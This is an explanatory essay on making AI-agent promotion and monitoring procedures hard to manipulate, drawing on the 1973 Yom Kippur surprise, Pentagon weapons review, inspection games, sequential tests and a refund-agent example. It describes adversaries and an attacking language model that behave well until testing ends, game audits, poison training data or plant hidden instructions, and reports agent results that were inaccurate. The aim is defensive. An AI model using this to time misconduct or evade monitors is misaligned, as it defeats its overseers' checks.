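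An opponent can also make real preparations look routine. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973. Earlier that year, Egypt had held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal, and had called up and released reservists more than 20 times. Its last exercise began on 1 October. On 4 October, Egypt announced that it was releasing some of the reservists, and about 20,000 went home.

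Israel could see much of the build-up, and it also received warnings from other sources.

| Date in 1973 | Warning | Why it had little effect |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan told Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian troops were in attack positions | Analysts believed that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt, and that Egypt wasn't ready |
| 1 and 3 October | Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer, wrote that the Egyptian exercise might conceal preparations for war | Siman-Tov's superior didn't pass the reports on to headquarters |
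| 4 and 5 October | The Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria | Military intelligence had no good explanation but still considered war unlikely |
| Night of 5 October | Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian informant, told the head of Israel's Mossad that war would start the next day | Israel began mobilising its reserves, but only hours before the attack |

Repeated exercises make mobilisation a less informative warning sign. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2% chance of an Egyptian attack in any given week. Suppose also that Egypt always mobilises before an attack, and mobilises in 5% of peaceful weeks. A mobilisation should then raise the analyst's estimate to about 29%. If Egypt instead mobilises in half of all peaceful weeks, a mobilisation should raise the estimate only to about 4%.

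An analyst who becomes less alarmed by mobilisations may therefore be reasoning correctly, but would be wrong to conclude that the next one will be harmless. By the formula for clean records, even 20 independent harmless call-ups are compatible with a chance of up to 14% that the next is real. Egypt's call-ups weren't independent, because Egypt chose which one would be real.

The lack of an attack also helped the reputation of those who had predicted there wouldn't be one. In the spring of 1973, Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, judged war unlikely while the army made expensive preparations. No war came, which gave people a reason to trust his judgement again in October.

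Historians disagree about how much the exercises mattered. Michael Handel, in *Perception, Deception and Surprise* (1976), treats deception and earlier false alarms as important causes of the failure. Uri Bar-Joseph, in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), argues that Israel had enough good information to see the attack coming. He mainly blames a few senior intelligence officers, including Zeira, who kept believing that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had better aircraft and missiles. Several of the warnings in the table had nothing to do with the exercises, which supports his view. But the exercises gave those officers an innocent explanation for the troops at the canal.

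The 1973 evidence is about human analysts. An AI system that learned from the same months of troop movements might also come to treat mobilisation as normal, but the case can't show how likely that is.

### What the Pentagon requires before fielding a weapon

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, works much like a promotion rule. It applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

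Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military fields it. Testing must provide enough confidence that the weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures fall outside what officials previously approved. The military must also watch for changes that call for more testing.

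This is stricter than AWS's rule, which doesn't list promotion as a reason to repeat adversarial tests. But whether a new review is required depends on which countermeasures the military expects. If the military doesn't know about an opponent's reserve mode, that mode can't prompt a review until the opponent uses it.

Systems exempt from the senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and certain supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles. The directive doesn't apply at all to unarmed platforms or to systems that aren't weapons. An AI system that identifies radars for a commander might therefore fall outside it, even if the commander relies on the results to choose targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system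 too.

A weapon's autonomy can also depend on how the military chooses to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission, although its operator reportedly still makes the final decision to attack. The military could give such a drone more autonomy by changing its operating rules, but the directive would require the senior review first unless an exemption applied.

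Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the review works. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it. In July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the US had fielded offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and of no official statement that it hadn't. The 2026 defence act adds a requirement to give notice of waivers under the directive, according to AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

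The policy may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still discussed the 2023 version, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a replacement by early December.

Congress may also write some of the rules into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that would require both the review and testing against adaptive opponents, and would create a record of failures and near misses. The House version was less specific, and Congress was still working on the bill in early December. The Pentagon had proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate's bill would make that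 office responsible for testing against adaptive opponents, so the cut could leave it with far fewer people to apply a stricter rule.

### What a simulated opponent can show

The National Academies called for the Air Force's testers to work closely with its red teams, which act as attackers. Once a red team finds a weakness, developers can train the system to resist the attack and testers can check whether the training worked. The study also recommended monitors that detect falling performance during operations. Testers can't try every trigger for a backdoor, but they can make a model fail on purpose and check that the monitor detects the failure. A monitor might also help when an opponent switches to reserve modes, provided someone can quickly find out which of the system's answers were wrong.

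Red teams can only simulate tactics that they have thought of or learned about. If they try ten ways of disguising a radar signal and the opponent uses an eleventh, good results on the first ten may be weak evidence of how the system will handle it.

Engineers who take apart a captured radar may be able to work out which frequencies and pulse patterns it can produce, including ones that nobody has recorded. They can then test an AI system across that whole range. But the opponent may load the modes it is holding back as software only when war begins, or change them after learning that a radar is missing. It may also have newer radars that nobody has captured.

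An opponent can also interfere with the training data. The National Academies point out that camouflage, concealment and deception can corrupt what a model learns, even when the Air Force's computers are secure. For example, an opponent could park decoy vehicles where it knows satellites will photograph them. If the photographs enter a training set with the decoys labelled as real vehicles, the model will learn to recognise the decoys instead of the real vehicles.

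There is little public information about what the Air Force has done with this advice. The most relevant later step is the White House memorandum, which applies to the whole national security system. It gave agencies until early October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI, though some of these may remain classified, and called for plans for an AI test range. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticised the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" to US training and doctrine, but this criticism wasn't specifically about AI testing.

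### How quickly performance falls in a war

The war in Ukraine should offer some of the best evidence of how AI-guided weapons perform against an opponent who adapts. Wood and Hamilton report that forces there can change their drones, software and electronic warfare within days. But they give no figures for how accurate AI-guided systems were before and after the other side adapted, and reliable public figures don't seem to exist.

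The closest well-known figure is for an older technology, the GPS-guided US artillery shell Excalibur. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the shell's success rate in Ukraine had dropped from 70% to 6% within six weeks as Russia adapted its jamming. This shows that an opponent can defeat a precise weapon within weeks, but not how quickly a trained model would lose accuracy, because Excalibur doesn't use AI to recognise targets.

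AI guidance is partly a response to jamming. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones that could adjust their course after losing radio contact, according to Just Security. An opponent would need something like decoys, netting or unusual paint to defeat drones that recognise targets by camera. These might take longer to deploy than a new jamming signal, or less time because soldiers can improvise them.

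Testing may also be too slow to keep up. Suppose the opponent changes tactics every $T$ days, and the military needs $D$ days to update a system and test it against the new tactics. The system in use has then passed a test against current tactics for only this share of the time:

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{D}{T}\right)$$

If updating and testing take 10 days and the opponent changes tactics every 40 days, the share is 75%. The share falls to 29% if the opponent changes tactics every two weeks, and to zero if the opponent changes them every week. Wood and Hamilton warn that testing a model can take longer than developing its next version. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review can run alongside development. That could reduce $D$, but it wouldn't reveal tactics the opponent hasn't used yet.

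Commanders may therefore have to choose between a tested model that has learned outdated tactics and an updated model that has had little testing. The old test results are an unreliable guide to the updated model, because even small changes to the training data can significantly change how a model behaves.

Frequent retraining also gives the opponent more chances to influence the model, since much of the new data comes from watching the opponent. For several weeks, the opponent could put out decoy vehicles under netting with a distinctive pattern. Analysts would correctly label them as decoys, and the updated model could learn to ignore anything under that netting. The opponent could then use the same netting to hide real vehicles.

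## How to make a promotion procedure harder to manipulate

A company can't measure how its agent handles an attack that nobody has sent yet, and a longer or stricter test doesn't solve this. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a general version of the point. Suppose a procedure promotes an agent that isn't under attack with probability at least $1-\gamma$, and then nobody checks its next $H$ actions. Attacks raise its failure rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$. An adversary who stays quiet until the promotion and then attacks causes, on average, at least this many extra failures:

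$$H\,(p_1-p_0)(1-\gamma)$$

If the procedure promotes good agents 90% of the time and attacks raise the failure rate from 1% to 50%, the attacks cause about 44 extra failures on average in the next 100 actions. A better statistical test can't guarantee fewer extra failures unless it also promotes fewer good agents.

The proof assumes that the adversary can tell when the promotion happens, that the promotion is permanent, that checking then stops, and that the adversary still has access. An operator can change some of these conditions and limit the damage each attack does.

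Hiding the date of the promotion gives limited protection. Singh gave an attacking language model only a signal, right 80% of the time, about whether testing had ended. On average, the model put the probability that testing had ended at 7% during testing and 74% afterwards.

### Staging the attacks that an adversary withholds

If real attackers stay away during probation, the operator can hire a red team to attack the agent instead, which provides evidence about $p_1$.

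The operator should keep the red team's results separate from the agent's ordinary record. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on 300 ordinary refund requests and wrongly pays 10 of 100 staged frauds. The combined failure rate is 2.5%, but that figure depends on how many staged frauds the operator chose to include. Adversaries partly control the share of fraud in real use, so the operator should set a separate maximum failure rate under attack and apply it no matter how well the agent handles ordinary requests.

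Red-team results are also easy to overinterpret. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that passing a targeted set of tests doesn't prove that a system is robust, even though finding a weakness proves that it isn't. Testers who look for difficult cases also can't use them to estimate average performance. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing can support a broader conclusion if the testers' method would eventually find a weakness whenever one existed, but warn against drawing one when the testers are weak.

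Even that broader conclusion covers only groups of cases that make up some minimum share of the inputs, so it does not cover an attack that an adversary is holding back, which does not appear in the inputs at all.

Red teaming is expensive because skilled people have to write new attacks after every fix. If they reuse the old attacks, the agent may pass only because it has learned to recognise them. Red teaming also misses any attack that the red team can't produce, as military testing does.

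### Choosing evidence that outsiders can't select

If an operator counts every case that arrives, an outsider can pad the record with easy ones. The operator can instead pick cases at random and have people review them carefully. But if most requests are easy, most of the random sample will be too, so the operator also needs to control the mix of easy and hard cases.

An operator can make the procedure harder to manipulate by using stratified sampling, which means dividing the cases into groups and sampling each group separately. If 3% of refund requests are difficult, a random sample of 300 contains only about nine of them. Even if the system handles all nine correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for difficult requests is 28%. The operator can instead sample 100 difficult requests and report their results separately. If the system handles all 100 correctly, the upper bound falls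 to 3%. To estimate the overall failure rate, the operator weights each group's failure rate by the group's normal share of requests.

Difficult cases also reveal more about an agent than easy ones. In an example from Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Dynamics*, a trustworthy agent succeeds 95% of the time and an untrustworthy one 30%. An operator who starts out thinking the agent is equally likely to be either should be about 99.7% confident that it is trustworthy after five straight successes. But if the tasks are so easy that the trustworthy agent succeeds 99.9% of the time and the untrustworthy one 99%, even 300 straight successes justify only 94% confidence.

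It also helps to group an AI system's track record by stakes. Success with €20 invoices is weak evidence that the system can handle €20,000 invoices, because forgers have reason to try much harder when the amount is larger.

The operator can also cap the share of evidence from any one source, the same protection that limits how far an attacker can move an anomaly detector's centre. If no customer account can supply more than 2% of a 300-case record, an outsider who wants to add 280 easy cases needs 47 accounts, which is still feasible if accounts are free.

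Each additional group needs testing, and outsiders may be able to exploit this by adding decoys. Singh analyses an operator that divides a fixed number of tests equally among all groups, including the decoys. With 1,000 tests and ten categories of request, each category gets 100 tests. If an outsider creates 40 bogus categories, each category gets only 20, and the upper bound on its failure rate after a clean result rises from 3% to 14%. The operator should therefore define the groups itself, before probation starts.

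A promotion procedure should also define success in advance. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) studies companies that game their own audits by exploiting the schedule, the evidence or the definitions of the measures. An outsider who learns the rules could exploit the same weaknesses.

Some recorded successes shouldn't count. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 84 passing results from AI agents on a benchmark of professional tasks. It tested whether regrading gave the same result, whether the agent had really worked out its answer, whether its report was accurate, and whether its score held up over five runs. Only 19 of the 84 passed all four checks. No outsider caused these problems, but an outsider who wants an agent to look ready benefits from every undeserved success. Repeating every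 task five times is expensive, so an operator might repeat only the difficult or high-stakes ones.

### Checking at times nobody can predict

In the experiment where an attacker gamed the warm-up, checking a random 20% of later questions undid most of the damage. The same approach works for an agent's actions. If the operator checks each action independently with probability $h$, the average number of unchecked attacks before the first checked one is

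$$\frac{1-h}{h}$$

If 20% of actions are checked at random, an attacker completes an average of four before one is checked, and has an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$) of completing ten in a row unchecked. Checking every fifth action would take the same work, but an attacker who worked out the pattern could avoid every check.

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when they began analysing how to verify arms-control agreements. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes later uses of the same models in auditing, insurance and pollution control. In an inspection game, one side decides whether to inspect and the other decides whether to break the rules. In the simplest version from *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), a violator gains 2 units if nobody inspects and loses 1 if somebody does. If obeying the rules earns nothing, breaking them is the better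 choice on average whenever the chance of inspection is below two-thirds.

In equilibrium, both sides act at random because neither can settle on a predictable choice. If the inspector always inspected, the other side would obey and the inspections would seem wasteful. If the inspector then stopped, the other side would again benefit from breaking the rules.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends this to an inspector with a limited number of inspections. Suppose there are two inspections to use over ten weeks, and getting caught ends the game without any further penalty. The inspector should choose the two weeks at random, with every pair equally likely. Someone who plans one violation then has an 80% chance of success in any given week. Waiting until both inspections are over is no better, because 20% of the time the second one falls in the last week and leaves no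 time to act.

If getting caught carries a penalty, the inspector benefits from publicly committing to a random schedule, as defenders in security games do by committing to a policy. The other side then obeys the rules until it has counted the last inspection, after which it is free to break them. An operator that checks every action with the same independent probability avoids this problem, because the checks never run out.

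The probability of an audit can vary by type of action. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an auditor who pays for each audit and commits to a separate audit probability for each type of claim. An operator could likewise check large payments more often than small ones.

Random checks work only if the attacker can't recognise them. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) states this assumption for an auditor who poses as an ordinary user. It also considers attackers who learn how often the auditor checks and attack rarely enough to go unnoticed. An auditor who makes four checks per cycle needs 11 cycles for a 99% chance of noticing an attacker who corrupts 10% of interactions, and 115 cycles if the attacker corrupts only 1%. Checking a random share of the agent's real actions avoids part of this problem, because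 each attack then has the same chance of being checked, however rarely the attacker acts.

Checking a small share of claims can work well against someone with a lot to lose. In simulations for *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), checking one randomly chosen claim out of four kept the rate of bad approvals at or below 1.2%, about the same as checking all four. The agents behaved well because they expected to be caught and penalised. A fraudster who can open a new account for free has much less reason to fear a penalty.

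*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that an agent's certification should also lose value over time unless the agent passes new audits at unpredictable times. Trust gained through a manipulated audit would then be temporary. Honest operators would face more audits too, and an attacker who needs to succeed only once could still act before the next audit.

### Tests that allow constant checking

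An operator who keeps checking new results needs a statistical test designed for repeated checks. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator checks once, after a planned number of cases. Checking after every case raises that chance. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test indefinitely is certain to see a false alarm.

Sequential tests solve this by treating the evidence as a series of bets. Suppose an operator will tolerate a failure rate of 1% and wants to detect one of 10%. It starts with a score of 1. Each failure multiplies the score by 10, because failures are ten times as likely at the higher rate. Each success multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. If the true failure rate is 1%, the expected score after the next case equals the current score:

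$$0.01 \times 10 + 0.99 \times \frac{0.90}{0.99} = 1$$

By Ville's inequality, the score then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the operator looks, so the operator can raise an alarm at 20. Two failures in the first 18 checks are enough to trigger it.

One way a quiet adversary can exploit this test is to let the agent build up a good record first. After 50 successes, the score has fallen to about 0.0085, so four failures in quick succession, instead of two, are needed to set off the alarm. The operator can prevent much of this by resetting the score at each promotion. Zhou and colleagues also develop versions that test for a change starting at an unknown time.

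An attacker can also keep the failure rate just high enough to be profitable. In this example, the score tends to fall whenever the failure rate is below about 4%. An attacker who keeps the rate at 3% causes three times the tolerated number of failures and will probably never trigger the alarm.

To close that gap, the operator can run several tests aimed at different failure rates and average their scores. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that this average remains valid even when the scores depend on each other. Singh proves that averaging over closely enough spaced rates limits the number of failures above the tolerated rate, whatever the attacker does. This limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of actions, so it becomes small relative to the number of actions as they accumulate.

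Singh also tested this against an attacking model that knew the rule and could see the current score. Over 24 planned tasks, the monitor reduced the average number of security violations from 12.00 to 3.81, partly by stopping the agent, which completed only 12.21 tasks on average. Violations per completed task fell less, from 50% to 31%.

These guarantees hold even when an adversary chooses each case in response to earlier results. But they depend on the operator recording outcomes correctly and on the monitor being able to stop the agent. They also cover only the testing period. If an attacker waits until probation is over, a sequential test can correctly show a low failure rate and still give no protection after the promotion.

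### Limiting what trust can buy

Random checks leave some attacks unchecked, so the operator should also limit how much each one can gain. Suppose earning trust costs an attacker $C$, each successful act gains at most $L$, and the first check ends the attack. The attacker expects to complete $(1-h)/h$ acts, so the plan loses money on average when

$$L < C\,\frac{h}{1-h}$$

If earning trust costs \$1,000 and the operator checks 20% of actions, each act must gain the attacker less than \$250.

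| Share of actions checked | Average unchecked acts before the first check | Chance of ten unchecked acts | Limit on gain per act, if trust costs \$1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 60% | \$53 |
| 20% | 4 | 11% | \$250 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1% | \$1,000 |

The calculation assumes that every check detects the attack and stops it before any damage. If reviewers miss half the attacks they check, the effective check rate is 10% and the limit drops from \$250 to \$111. If they catch every attack they check, but only after payment, the attacker also keeps the last payment and the limit is \$200. A review that takes several days also gives the attacker time to act again.

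The attacker must also be after money. Someone who wants to damage the company may happily lose \$1,000 doing it.

$C$ is the hardest number to estimate. A forger who waits for the company to promote its agent spends almost nothing, so any limit low enough to deter them would be too low to be useful. Once the agent has autonomy, other attackers can also exploit it without having helped it earn that trust. The operator can partly fix this by requiring each customer or supplier to build up its own record before the agent may deal with it unsupervised, similar to the dues Friedman and Resnick describe.

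AWS also prevents a new agent from gaining extra permissions by working through a trusted one. When one agent delegates an action to another, the action gets the lowest tier of any agent in the chain.

The limit can start low and rise over time. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other's intentions. In the best arrangements, the stakes generally start small and grow, and good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first. In a summary of the wider research project, Watson explains that a partner with no interest in long-term cooperation may cheat early, while the stakes are small.

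An attacker's best time to strike depends on how fast the stakes rise. Suppose a fraudster plans a single theft and values money a month from now at 10% less than money today. If the limit rises by 5% a month, waiting a month makes the theft worth about 5% less, so the fraudster should strike immediately. If the limit doubles each month, waiting a month makes the theft worth 80% more. The slow schedule is safer, but it takes 33 months to raise a limit from \$20 to \$100.

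Building trust slowly can also hurt honest partners. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) reports experiments in which some players could choose among three levels of trust, while others had to trust fully or not at all. In the basic game, a betrayed player lost 4 points at the lowest level of trust and 24 at the highest. The option to start small raised players' combined earnings in only one of four comparisons, where the gains from trusting were relatively small and some of the partners were computers programmed always to betray. In the other three, most people were willing to trust fully anyway, and starting small either made no difference to combined earnings or reduced them.

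Small early stakes can also encourage a bad partner to behave well for longer. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* found in online experiments that smaller initial stakes gave the other party more reason to protect its reputation, and the players who did the trusting earned more as a result. An operator might not see the same benefit with an attacker who wants one large gain and is willing to wait for it.

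### Fast demotion that outsiders can't easily trigger

An operator must be able to stop a failing agent quickly, but under AWS's rule an outsider can cause a demotion by planting one phrase. The operator can reduce this risk by responding to weak evidence with a milder step than demotion.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends gradual escalation, in which weak evidence leads to closer scrutiny, moderate evidence to restrictions, and strong evidence to sanctions. For an agent that makes payments, a suspicious phrase could hold up one request until a person reviews it. One confirmed wrong payment could pause that type of payment for a day, and several could lead to the agent's demotion.

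The demotion rule should count the agent's confirmed mistakes and ignore attacks that it resisted. An outsider can then force a demotion only with an attack that works, in which case the agent probably should lose some autonomy. Separate tiers for each skill would also limit the disruption, because a weakness in handling refunds wouldn't stop the agent from answering delivery questions.

Confirming a mistake takes time, and the agent may do more damage in the meantime. AWS's design records the state of the system before each action so that operators can recover from a mistake, and it includes an emergency stop that blocks every tool call, typically within seconds. If only people can use the emergency stop, an outsider has to deceive one of them to trigger it.

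An outsider can still overload the staff who review held requests. If the staff can review 200 a day and the outsider sends 1,000 suspicious ones, genuine customers may wait for days, and managers may decide to switch the screening off. Limiting how many requests each new account can send makes this harder, but an outsider with enough accounts can still do it.

### A refund agent, from probation to promotion

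Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to issue refunds without approval. It first decides how much the agent could safely pay. Customers become eligible for automatic refunds after a year of purchases. The shop estimates that a fraudster who built up this history and resold the goods would lose \$200, and that its reviewers catch 80% of the frauds they check.

If the reviewers check 20% of refunds, they stop 16% of frauds, and the formula gives a limit of about \$38. If they check half, the limit is \$133. The shop sets its limits slightly below these amounts.

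| Refund | Who decides | Share that a person checks before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to \$35 | The agent, after its first promotion | 20% |
| \$35 to \$125 | The agent, after its second promotion | 50% |
| Over \$125, or to a customer with less than a year's history | A person | 100% |

During probation, a person must approve every refund. To gather evidence on small refunds, the shop randomly selects 200 easy and 100 difficult requests, with at most three from any one customer. Reviewers make their own decisions before they see the agent's. The agent makes no mistakes, so the upper bounds on its failure rates are 1.5% for easy requests and 3% for difficult ones.

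Meanwhile, a red team submits 300 staged frauds through accounts that look like ordinary customers. They include altered receipts, false complaints about missing parcels and messages with hidden instructions. The agent approves 24 of them. The shop fixes the weaknesses it can find, the red team writes 300 new frauds, and the agent approves six. The upper bound is now about 4%, below the 5% maximum the shop set in advance. A manager looks at the separate results and lets the agent issue refunds of up to \$35 by itself, with a total limit of \$2,000 a day.

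A fraudster who pads the record with easy requests gains little, because the difficult requests have to meet their own standard. A fraudster who waits for the promotion can expect to get about five refunds before a check catches the fraud, worth at most \$184 in total, which is less than the \$200 it cost to build up the account. A competitor who plants suspicious phrases in refund requests delays only those requests.

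The shop resets its sequential test at the promotion and feeds it the results of the random checks. If the test raises an alarm, the agent needs approval for refunds again but keeps its other permissions. After three months without an alarm, the shop repeats the sampling and the staged attacks for refunds between \$35 and \$125, and only then considers the second promotion.

A fraud that the reviewers can't recognise would still get through. Suppose customers return convincing fakes and keep the real products, and the red team hasn't thought of this. The random checks would find nothing wrong, and the sequential test would record only successes. The daily limit would then be the shop's main protection. If the shop checks its stock monthly, it could lose up to \$60,000 before discovering the fakes. A weekly check would reduce that to \$14,000.
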